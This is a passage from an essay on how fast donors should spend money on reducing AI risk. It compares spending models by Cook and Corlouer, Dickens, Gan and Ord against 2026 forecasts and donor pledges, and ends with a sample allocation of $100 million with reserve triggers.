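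The tool has about forty inputs. Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and about some for only that long, so the table is better evidence about which beliefs matter than about the correct spending rate. In November 2022 he added a calculation that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain. It gave a best fixed rate of 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 per cent until then and 6 per cent afterwards. He used few random samples and called the results preliminary.

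Those rates, 4 to 6 per cent, are far below 35 per cent, and the lowest equals the simple 4 per cent rule that the main schedules beat. A fixed rate has to work tolerably well whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060, so it can't be ideal for either. A funder who is very unsure when AGI will arrive should give these lower rates more weight than the most dramatic number in the table, and should plan to change her rate as she learns more.

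Cook and Corlouer also built a model in which the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and uses some of it up on direct work that loses about 40 per cent of its value each year. She should use up 5 to 10 per cent of the stock each year if the median arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3 per cent if it is 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer thought that both models supported higher spending, but for the later dates this one mostly supports building and saving capacity.

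The model's schedules also start the heaviest spending after the single most likely arrival date. Cook and Corlouer explained that the stock was still growing faster than the probability of AGI was falling. A commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether to reject the model. The result follows from the model's assumptions, but those include a growth rate that starts at 40 per cent a year and never falls below 20, which few movements have sustained for decades.

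### Trammell's criticism and Cook's response

Cook and Corlouer could also include a "fire alarm", an event after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If she can spend 10 per cent of her money in the six months after the alarm, the result is 36 per cent better than with no alarm. If she has a year and can spend 20 per cent, it is 56 per cent better. Surprisingly, it is also best for her to spend more before the alarm than she would if there were none.

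Trammell commented that the value of spending after the alarm, compared with spending before it, seemed to depend on the units of money. Cook meant late research spending to be less effective, so he gave it an exponent of 0.05, compared with 0.3 for early spending. Measured in millions of dollars, spending of $1 billion a year is 1,000, and 1,000^0.05 is about 18 per cent of 1,000^0.3, so late spending looks much worse. Measured in billions, the same spending is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so late spending looks just as good as early spending. At half a billion dollars a year, also measured in billions, late spending looks better.

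Cook replied that his main results assumed no spending after the alarm. He had also counted money in millions and started with thousands of them, so the comparison did not reverse. He suggested using the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiplying the later returns by a constant, so that late spending would be worse by the same factor in any currency.

That is a good defence of the table, but the gains of 36 and 56 per cent depend on the error, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much to hold for an alarm. Cook later said he had not recalculated the results with a corrected method. The 4 to 6 per cent figure should be less affected, because in that calculation he allowed spending after an alarm but gave it the same returns as spending before.

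Trammell had a more basic objection. If one funder controls the whole budget, choosing a schedule is an ordinary optimisation problem, and he thought the model was largely on the right track for that case. But a funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes the problem a game. He said this was partly why his own work had reached different conclusions. He also thought the mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable, though he had only skimmed the post.

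Cook answered that funders worried about AI risk share a goal, so they behave enough like a single actor. That was more plausible in 2022, when a few wealthy people provided most of the money, than it is now. A donor who wants strict regulation and a foundation that owns a large part of an AI company have quite different goals.

Another commenter was tempted by an easy gain of up to 35 per cent, but thought that lowering standards enough to spend so fast would be a terrible idea, and concluded that the model must be wrong somewhere. They suggested that very high spending might do harm, for instance by giving effective altruism a reputation for waste, or that funders had run out of good projects. In the model, extra money always does some good, however fast the funder spends it. If a badly chosen grant can set back the whole field, the best spending rate could be far lower.

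### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens had earlier compared several simpler models of the same question in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020), and found that they did not strongly favour either option. Giving later looked better in the simplest model, but a growing movement or more spending by outsiders made giving now look better. If donors could reduce the risk only temporarily, their best strategy was to spend a proportion of the budget in each period.

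*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) presents a model specific to AI. In the model, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives. If they have, everyone survives and the donors can spend the rest of their money on other good things.

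| Median time until AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |
| About 30 years | A peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens therefore agrees with Cook and Corlouer that donors should spend faster when AGI is closer, but his highest rate equals the lowest in their table.

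Much of the difference probably comes from what Dickens assumed about leftover money. In his model, survival is worth the logarithm of the donors' remaining money. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and minimised the chance of extinction. Optimal spending in that draft was much higher each decade, and under some conditions it was best to spend everything at once. A commenter preferred the draft, arguing that a donor's remaining money is trivial compared with humanity's survival. Dickens replied that he had changed the model because the link between dates and spending is more convincing if it holds even when donors have other uses for their money.

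That is a reasonable way to test whether dates matter, but it makes the 5 per cent figure a poor guide for a donor who wants to prevent extinction. The logarithm also makes the answer depend on the units used to count money, a problem much like the one Trammell found. Suppose donors have $1 billion and count it in millions. Surviving with all of it is worth 6.9 and surviving with half is worth 6.2, so they would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction to avoid spending half. If they count in single dollars, they would accept only about a 3 per cent chance. If they count in billions, the logarithm is zero, and surviving with the whole sum would be no better than extinction.

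Dickens also assumed that donors can turn any amount of money into research at once. This makes waiting look too good, because in his model nobody has to find researchers, train them or wait for their results.

In the comments, he adapted the model to labour. He supposed that the field had 1 per cent of the workers it needed, that recruiting and training would increase its capacity by 20 per cent a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was then for everyone to build capacity until 2050, and for about 30 per cent of each decade's labour to go to research after that. He was not sure that he had modelled labour correctly. The plan would also be disastrous if AGI arrived in 2035, because nobody would have done any research. It depends on nearly three decades of 20 per cent annual growth, which a field with five years left would not have.

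### What has changed since 2022

When Cook and Corlouer chose their arrival dates, the median forecast for AGI on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 2040, with a 25% chance that it would arrive after 2072. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In December, the estimate on the question with the earlier 2040 median was 15 April 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts from several independent methods had moved towards earlier dates and that the gap between optimists and pessimists had narrowed.

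Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a decisive change even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they write that an AI system better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They based this partly on an estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI.

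The Metaculus estimate in December 2026 leaves a little over three years, a shorter period than any Cook and Corlouer modelled. The 2030 column of their table doesn't apply, because in 2022 a median of 2030 left about eight years. Their equations suggest spending even faster than 25 to 35 per cent a year, but a fund can't usefully spend half its money in a year if its grantees need two years to hire people. They assumed that returns to spending diminish at the same rate every year, and admitted that a shortage of grantmakers and good projects might make this wrong.

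The nearer date also doesn't necessarily mean that the donor should concentrate on early arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that she should weight each possible date by its probability and by how much her money could achieve if AGI arrived then. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in twelve, and her money would do twice as much good in the longer case. The longer case would then account for two-thirds of the good she can expect to do, so she should mostly plan for it. Cook and Corlouer's formula includes this kind of weighting, but Metaculus's median does not.

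The amount of money available has changed even more than the dates. Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting fund of $4 billion for AI risk, based on an estimate that the whole effective altruism community had $32.3 billion. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt within three weeks of their post. Cook acknowledged that a new version would have to assume less money and earlier dates.

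Much new money has appeared since then. *AI 161 Part 2* puts the OpenAI Foundation alone at over $100 billion, but criticises it for promising to spend less than 1 per cent of this in 2026. So a model with one funder and $4 billion overstates the money available in November 2022 and greatly understates the money available now. Adding the foundation's money to the model would not fix this, because the other donors don't control it.

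Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their analysis was that it left out research paid for by others. The omission hardly matters if others do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's own schedule makes little difference. They hoped funders might help move the world from the first situation to the second. A donor in 2026 is probably somewhere between the two, depending on the problem. AI companies will pay for research that makes their products obey users, so she should hesitate to spend quickly on that. The companies have less reason to pay for research on how governments could restrain them.

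### Spending during the takeoff itself

MacAskill and Davidson would keep most philanthropic money for the intelligence explosion, but a donor who agrees still has to choose when in that period to spend it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a related choice for an AI company dividing its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In the model, without any new rules, the company gives safety research 5 per cent of its computing power, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months, and the chance of losing control of AI is 75 per cent.

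If the company diverts more computing power from its customers to safety research, and diverts more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent. Early research helps more because knowledge gained in the second month reduces the danger in every later month, not only at the end, as knowledge gained in the seventeenth does. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the company should spend more on safety early on, relative to what customers receive, unless safety research quickly becomes more productive.

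In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes normal development. Because computing power quadruples each year in this scenario, after a year's delay the company can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, even when safety research is about as unproductive as it can be without the plan failing.

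These percentages come from a hypothetical scenario, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan writes about a company's computing power, not a donor's money, but the reason for spending early applies to both. A donor who saves her money for the intelligence explosion should plan to spend much of it near the beginning, unless she expects AI systems to become much better at safety research partway through.

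### Opportunities that the models leave out

None of these models includes an important opportunity that appears without warning and then disappears. In Dickens's model, the arrival of AGI can surprise donors, but until then they can always buy as much research as they can afford. In Gan's model, the company knows how danger rises with capability.

Cook and Corlouer include unforeseen events only in the discount rate, which covers "any unknown unknowns" that carry some risk each year. The discount rate would have to be about 13 per cent a year to reduce something's value to a fifth over twelve years. Cook was 90 per cent confident that the right rate was between 0.5 and 5 per cent. A donor who believes that four-fifths of the later opportunities will be invisible or gone is therefore worried about a much larger loss than Cook's range allows for.

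Raising the discount rate to 13 per cent would also misrepresent her worry. The rate reduces the value of AGI going well in 2038 by the same amount whether she spends in 2027 or 2037. A higher rate favours earlier spending only because it gives more relative weight to AGI arriving early. A missed opportunity, by contrast, makes late spending less useful even if AGI arrives exactly when she expected.

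The rising price of influence is closer to what the funder needs, but it rises smoothly and she knows the whole path in advance, so she can buy influence before it becomes expensive. She never finds out in 2031 that a committee made the important decision in 2029. With the fire alarm, she knows even more, because she gets exact notice of the event she was saving for.

All this makes the models too favourable to holding money, but the donor shouldn't necessarily spend faster, since she can't aim the extra money at opportunities she can't foresee. A better model would let her pay to increase her chance of noticing and using such opportunities, and would include the cost of false alarms.

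She would still have to estimate *v*. One way is for a foundation to list the forty most useful grants it made or missed in 2021, and ask how many it could have predicted a year ahead and how many it could still make today. If only ten were still available in 2026, that would suggest a *v* of about 0.25 over five years, before counting new opportunities. The list would leave out everything the foundation never noticed, so it should also ask its grantees, and a few people who turned down its money, what it missed.

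## Which spending to do now and which to hold

A donor who decides to spend a third of her fund this year still has to choose what to spend it on. The spending models don't help much, because they distinguish at most two or three kinds of work. A fellowship, a draft law and a laboratory experiment lose very different amounts of value if delayed two years.

### Ord's sorting of early and late work

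In his 2014 essay, Ord sorted work by how much it gains from an early start. Growth, self-improvement and changes of course should come early. Direct work on a specific risk should mostly come late, when people can understand the risk better.

Changing course means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. Each year this continues, more people learn the wrong skills. Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year, and better direction would make that spending 10 per cent more useful. The correction is worth $1 billion if the field has ten years left, and $200 million if it has two.

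Improving one's abilities should come early because there is then more time to use them, which is why people go to university at twenty and not at sixty. Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. He includes gaining political influence, but that example is doubtful. On Cook and Corlouer's figures, influence over AI companies that a donor buys in 2027 will have shrunk to about a tenth by 2036, while research will have kept about three-quarters of its value. A donor should therefore pay for knowledge and skills early, and either buy influence closer to the time or budget for maintaining it.

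Growth covers investing money and recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in more recruits. This multiplying effect lasts only until the most interested people have joined. After that, a larger movement, like a new skill, is worth more when there is more time left to use it.

He made an exception for research with many stages that have to be done in order, but he was least sure of this part of his argument. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. A couple of years may be enough for a research project, but an organisation needs longer to earn ministers' trust.

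Ord's sorting also leaves out opportunities that close. Research on how two countries could verify a treaty is specific direct work, so his sorting would leave it until late, but it may be worthless once one country is clearly ahead. Some direct work also takes a long time. A commenter on the forum version of Carol N's post mentions growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, and argues that people should do this well before AGI because the risk of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to it.

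So the donor can't delay every direct grant. She has to ask how much value each one would lose if she made it two years later. The treaty research could lose all of its value, while a safety test designed for this year's models would lose almost none and might improve, because she could aim it at the models of 2029.

### MacAskill's three categories

MacAskill divides a donor's options differently, into ordinary giving, investing to give more soon, and spending now to be able to give well at the crucial time. Carol N quotes him as saying that this preparatory spending will often look best.

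GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, offers a clear example of preparation outside AI safety. It can pay only people who have mobile phones. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the charity raised money in 2026 for a supply chain that could provide many more phones, because it hopes for a surge of donations from people who work in AI. The supply chain does little good until those donations arrive.

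Carol N partly agrees with MacAskill about preparation, but sees little difference between preparation and ordinary giving. The history of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, supports her view. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and paid for its research. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that when a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse what had happened. Ordinary research grants had funded a team that was ready for an unforeseen emergency.

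But the overlap is only partial. Carol N's main example of a large opportunity is election spending. A television advertisement may be worth buying if it puts a wiser leader in office, but it isn't preparation, because it leaves nothing for next year's donors to build on.

If MacAskill thinks preparation often looks best, and she is right that many ordinary grants are preparation, he should want large donors to make more of those grants now than he would if the categories were separate.

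### Five per cent or half

Carol N reports that MacAskill's unpublished draft proposes that a large donor give away 5 per cent of their current budget by the end of 2029. She proposes 30 to 50 per cent for Manifund over the same period. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2029, that is less than 2 per cent of the current budget a year for the large donor and 10 to 17 per cent for Manifund.

Both figures are shares of what the donor has today. Suppose she has $20 billion and whatever she keeps grows tenfold. If she gives half now, she gives $10 billion early and $100 billion later, so over 90 per cent of her dollars go out after 2029. If she gives MacAskill's 5 per cent now, over 99 per cent do. Manifund's proposal would therefore still leave most of the giving until after 2029 if MacAskill is right about investment returns, but if her money only holds its value, she will have given away up to half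 of it by 2029.

MacAskill does see good opportunities now, and Carol N quotes him as putting them at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". A donor with $20 billion who spent 5 per cent of it by the end of 2029 would spend about $330 million a year, so his two figures are consistent for a fund of roughly that size.

Carol N replies that it is easy to spend more, and suggests giving $100 million to Manifund's regranting programme, which lets chosen individuals make grants, or buying Hampshire College. She is partly joking, and Manifund has an interest in donors giving early. Donors could spend a few hundred million dollars quickly, but she needs to show that the money would do more good now than later.

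Coefficient Giving's experience in 2026 is better evidence that MacAskill's estimate is too low. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because its staff could be busy helping to start new organisations. But by the autumn, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its commitments to AI safety, to over $1 billion, and was still turning down proposals it considered good. A funder may persuade itself to accept weaker proposals as its budget grows, but Coefficient Giving would have to be very wrong about its grants for good opportunities to total only a few hundred million dollars a year.

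### Small donors and large ones

In their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson find the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. The limited size of today's opportunities helps explain why. If good projects can absorb $300 million this year, a donor with $20 billion could fund them all with 1.5 per cent of her money and would need another use for the rest. A donor with $100 million could spend everything this year and fund only the best third.

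By this standard, almost everyone is a small donor. But being small also has disadvantages. Employing ten people to follow the technology closely costs $2 million a year, which is 2 per cent of a $100 million fund and twice the whole of a $1 million fund. Someone with $1 million therefore can't run her own reserve and spend it in response to events. She can join a pooled fund that does, or give now. An individual is also much more likely than a foundation to lose interest over a decade.

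A small donor who gives now has to consider what larger funders are already paying for. If Coefficient Giving would have funded a project in full, a $1 million gift from her only saves Coefficient Giving $1 million. She should look for projects it can't or won't fund, or for organisations that want a second funder so that they don't depend on one.

### Planning for a date nobody knows

Ord's sorting assumed that the technology was 25 to 35 years away. As the date gets closer, early investments have less time to pay off, and a donor who doesn't know the date has to decide which projects are still worth starting.

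In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates how much the possible arrival of transformative AI reduces the value of writing a book. He reckons a book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the writing, the publisher's delays and the time readers take to act on it. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

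The same calculation applies to starting a research field, training students or climbing the ranks of a government department. Under Ord's dates, a five-year project is worth starting if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as one that produces results immediately. Under Metaculus's forecast, which has a median of April 2030, the project has less than an even chance of finishing in time, so it would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for when the technology might arrive. He says the best option is often several times better than the next best.

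He also recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He wants governments and universities to hedge more. But he thinks the people who already work on AI's risks may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging, and so neglecting work that takes five years or more. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he said that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, and that self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. If he is right, a donor who follows MacAskill's advice could be saving for an event that never happens.

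The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival is that fewer people are preparing for it and an AI takeover is more likely in that case. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, also from Forethought, argues in response that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that survives is better. It compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two people separately estimated how good the future would be in each case without a takeover. One rated it 29 per cent better for 2035 than for 2027, and the other 54 per cent better. By those estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

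The estimators admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 on top. They guessed many of the inputs, including the chance that the people in power will have good enough values, which one of them put at 65 per cent for 2035 and the other at 19.5 per cent. Their numbers are too weak to choose a year with, but the reasoning is sound, and it changes what a donor should prepare for according to what she wants:

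- Researchers and policy experts who can start at once on preventing a takeover probably do the most good if AI comes early.
- Funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for dates closer to 2035.
- Anyone who mainly wants to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided should tentatively plan for dates such as 2045.

Forethought gives funders a later date than researchers mostly because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Someone with $100 million doesn't have that problem. If she already knows people who could use the money, her position is closer to a researcher's, and she should give more weight than a very large foundation does to the possibility of the technology arriving early.

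The date also affects which organisations she should build. Forethought thinks that outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices, and a strong AI safety community in China are worth much more if AI comes in 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are worth most if it comes soon.

### Why Coefficient Giving is speeding up

Coefficient Giving has mostly decided against waiting. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

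It gives two main reasons. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, perhaps within a few years. A wave of new donors may also be coming, and organisations should be large enough to use the donors' money well. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

The second reason is that Coefficient Giving expects other donors to give more, and it is paying now for the organisations they will need. Another donor with the same expectation might hold back and let the others pay. Coefficient Giving's approach makes sense if the new donors arrive and want to fund these organisations. If they don't, it will have helped its grantees grow to a size that only it can support, and it will have to keep funding them or let them shrink.

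To move faster, it now needs only one person besides the investigating grantmaker to approve most grants. It took 12 days from first discussion to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also made its largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

These sums are commitments, some of which grantees will take years to spend. Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three. Committing $1 billion in a year is therefore less hurried than it sounds, and the commitment gives grantees the confidence to hire.

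Berger's evidence for making grants early is a programme now called MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was some students' side project. Its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups a year, each with about 100 fellows, and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. Berger chose this example because it succeeded, and many grants of the same size must have failed. But a funder can afford many failures at $250,000 each. If one grant in fifty did as well as MATS, all fifty would have cost $12.5 million.

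One team at Coefficient Giving plans for transformative AI that arrives within the next few years, while the others spread their grants across different possible arrival dates. Coefficient Giving says that most of its AI work would be worth doing even if the technology took much longer.

### Money pledged, available and spent

The new donors have promised far more than they can yet give. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of the Anthropic pledges, and *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the foundation's holdings.

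| Source | Held or pledged | What has to happen before grantees get it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The foundation has to turn shares, and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, into cash |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's matching shares | About $70 billion | Most staff can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
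| Anthropic's seven founders | About $112 billion | Some shares stay locked for up to a year after the November listing, and the founders may change their minds |

These add up to more than $400 billion, but they are not equally firm. Anthropic has already put the shares into its public benefit fund, though it owns and controls the fund. The founders have promised 80 per cent of their shares, but the company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. All of the sums also change with share prices. Anthropic's fund, staff pledges and matching shares were together worth about $156 billion on the company's first day of trading and $144 billion two trading days later.

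The amount spent is tiny by comparison. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, says the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. Over the past eight months it has approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million. In his interview with Smith, Berger cites a model by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, in which the new donors spend 10 per cent of their assets a year. At that rate the foundation would give almost $17 billion a year.

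The pace could pick up quickly once the shares can be sold. People who have watched AI change their own work may want to give sooner than earlier rich donors, but the historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe". A donor who wants to act before the new money arrives therefore has until at least the spring of 2027, and probably much longer.

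Much of the new money may also never reach her field. In October, the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will not use its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. If she wants to fund campaigns to regulate AI companies, she should not count on either the foundation or Anthropic's fund to do so later.

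### Dividing $100 million

The donor with $100 million can sort her spending by how much each part would lose if she waited. The table gives one division for a planning date of 2030, close to Metaculus's median, and another for 2040, close to Ord's. The amounts are judgements rather than model outputs.

| Purpose | Technology expected around 2030 | Technology expected around 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people close to the technology | $10 million, for six years | $22 million, for sixteen years |
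| Training and new organisations | $20 million, by the end of 2028 | $20 million, over ten years |
| Direct work that can't wait | $25 million | $10 million |
| Trial grants for specific research | $10 million | $5 million |
| Reserve | $35 million | $43 million |
| Spent by the end of 2029, leaving out the reserve | $61 million | $27 million |

The ten people cost $2 million a year, and the calculations use a 5 per cent return on her unspent money. She pays them for longer than she would need to if the technology arrived on the planning date, because there is about an even chance that it comes later.

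If a funder plans for transformative AI to arrive in 2030, she spends her training money on people who can be useful within a year or two, such as experienced officials who want to learn about AI and new grantmakers. If she plans for 2040, she can start with students and junior politicians, and give new organisations small sums until they have shown what they can do.

If she expects the technology in 2030, her direct spending might be $10 million on research into verifying a deal between the United States and China, $8 million on helping officials use powerful AI securely, and $7 million on lawyers to draft expiry dates into new laws. If she expects it in 2040, she would keep the $7 million, because legislatures are writing those laws now regardless of when the technology arrives. She would start the verification research with $3 million and leave secure AI to governments, which will have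 time to arrange it themselves.

The funder makes trial grants to learn which researchers and problems deserve more money. She makes fewer if the technology is further away, because the results will be out of date by the time she needs them.

She writes down now what will release the reserve and what the money will buy. For the 2030 plan, the document might read:

- Release $7 million when a committee of the American Congress advances a bill with binding limits on AI, or two governments open formal talks on such limits. Spend it on drafting and expert advice.
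- Release $10 million when two leading AI companies report that AI systems choose and run most of their research projects. Spend it on AI labour for safety research, and on people to check the results.
- Release $7 million if AI shares fall by half within a year. Spend it on keeping good grantees open after their other funders have lost money.
- Let the ten people spend up to $1 million at any time without asking.
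- From January 2030, release a quarter of whatever is left every year, regardless of events.

No single event releases more than a third of the reserve, so one false alarm can't use it up. The political trigger goes off at the committee stage because the final vote would be too late to change the text. The reserve has to hold enough government bonds to pay for the third item, since she would need that money just when her shares had collapsed. The yearly release means she will eventually spend the money even if she chose the wrong triggers. For 2040, she could keep the same triggers and lower the yearly release from a quarter to a tenth.

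Moving the date back ten years adds only $8 million to the reserve, partly because she has to pay the ten people for longer. It has a larger effect on how fast she spends the rest. By the end of 2029 she would have spent 61 per cent of her money under the 2030 plan and 27 per cent under the later one. Both are far above MacAskill's 5 per cent, but he was advising large donors. A donor with $20 billion who copied the 2030 plan would have to spend over $4 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to give to all its causes in 2026.

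She may pick the wrong date. If she plans for 2040 and the technology arrives in 2030, she will have over $70 million left but few people who can use it, after three years of modest training grants. If she plans for 2030 and it arrives in 2040, she will have to take about $12 million from the reserve to keep her ten people in place, leaving $23 million for everything else. A donor who mainly fears an AI takeover should probably worry more about spending too late, while one who cares most about what people do with the technology afterwards has more reason to worry about running out of money.

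She can start spending $27 million now, before she settles the date. Both plans pay the ten people $6 million by the end of 2029 and spend at least $6 million on training, $10 million on direct work and $5 million on trial grants. The other $34 million depends on the date. Most of it is for training and for direct work that loses value quickly if the technology is close, so she should decide on it within months rather than years.
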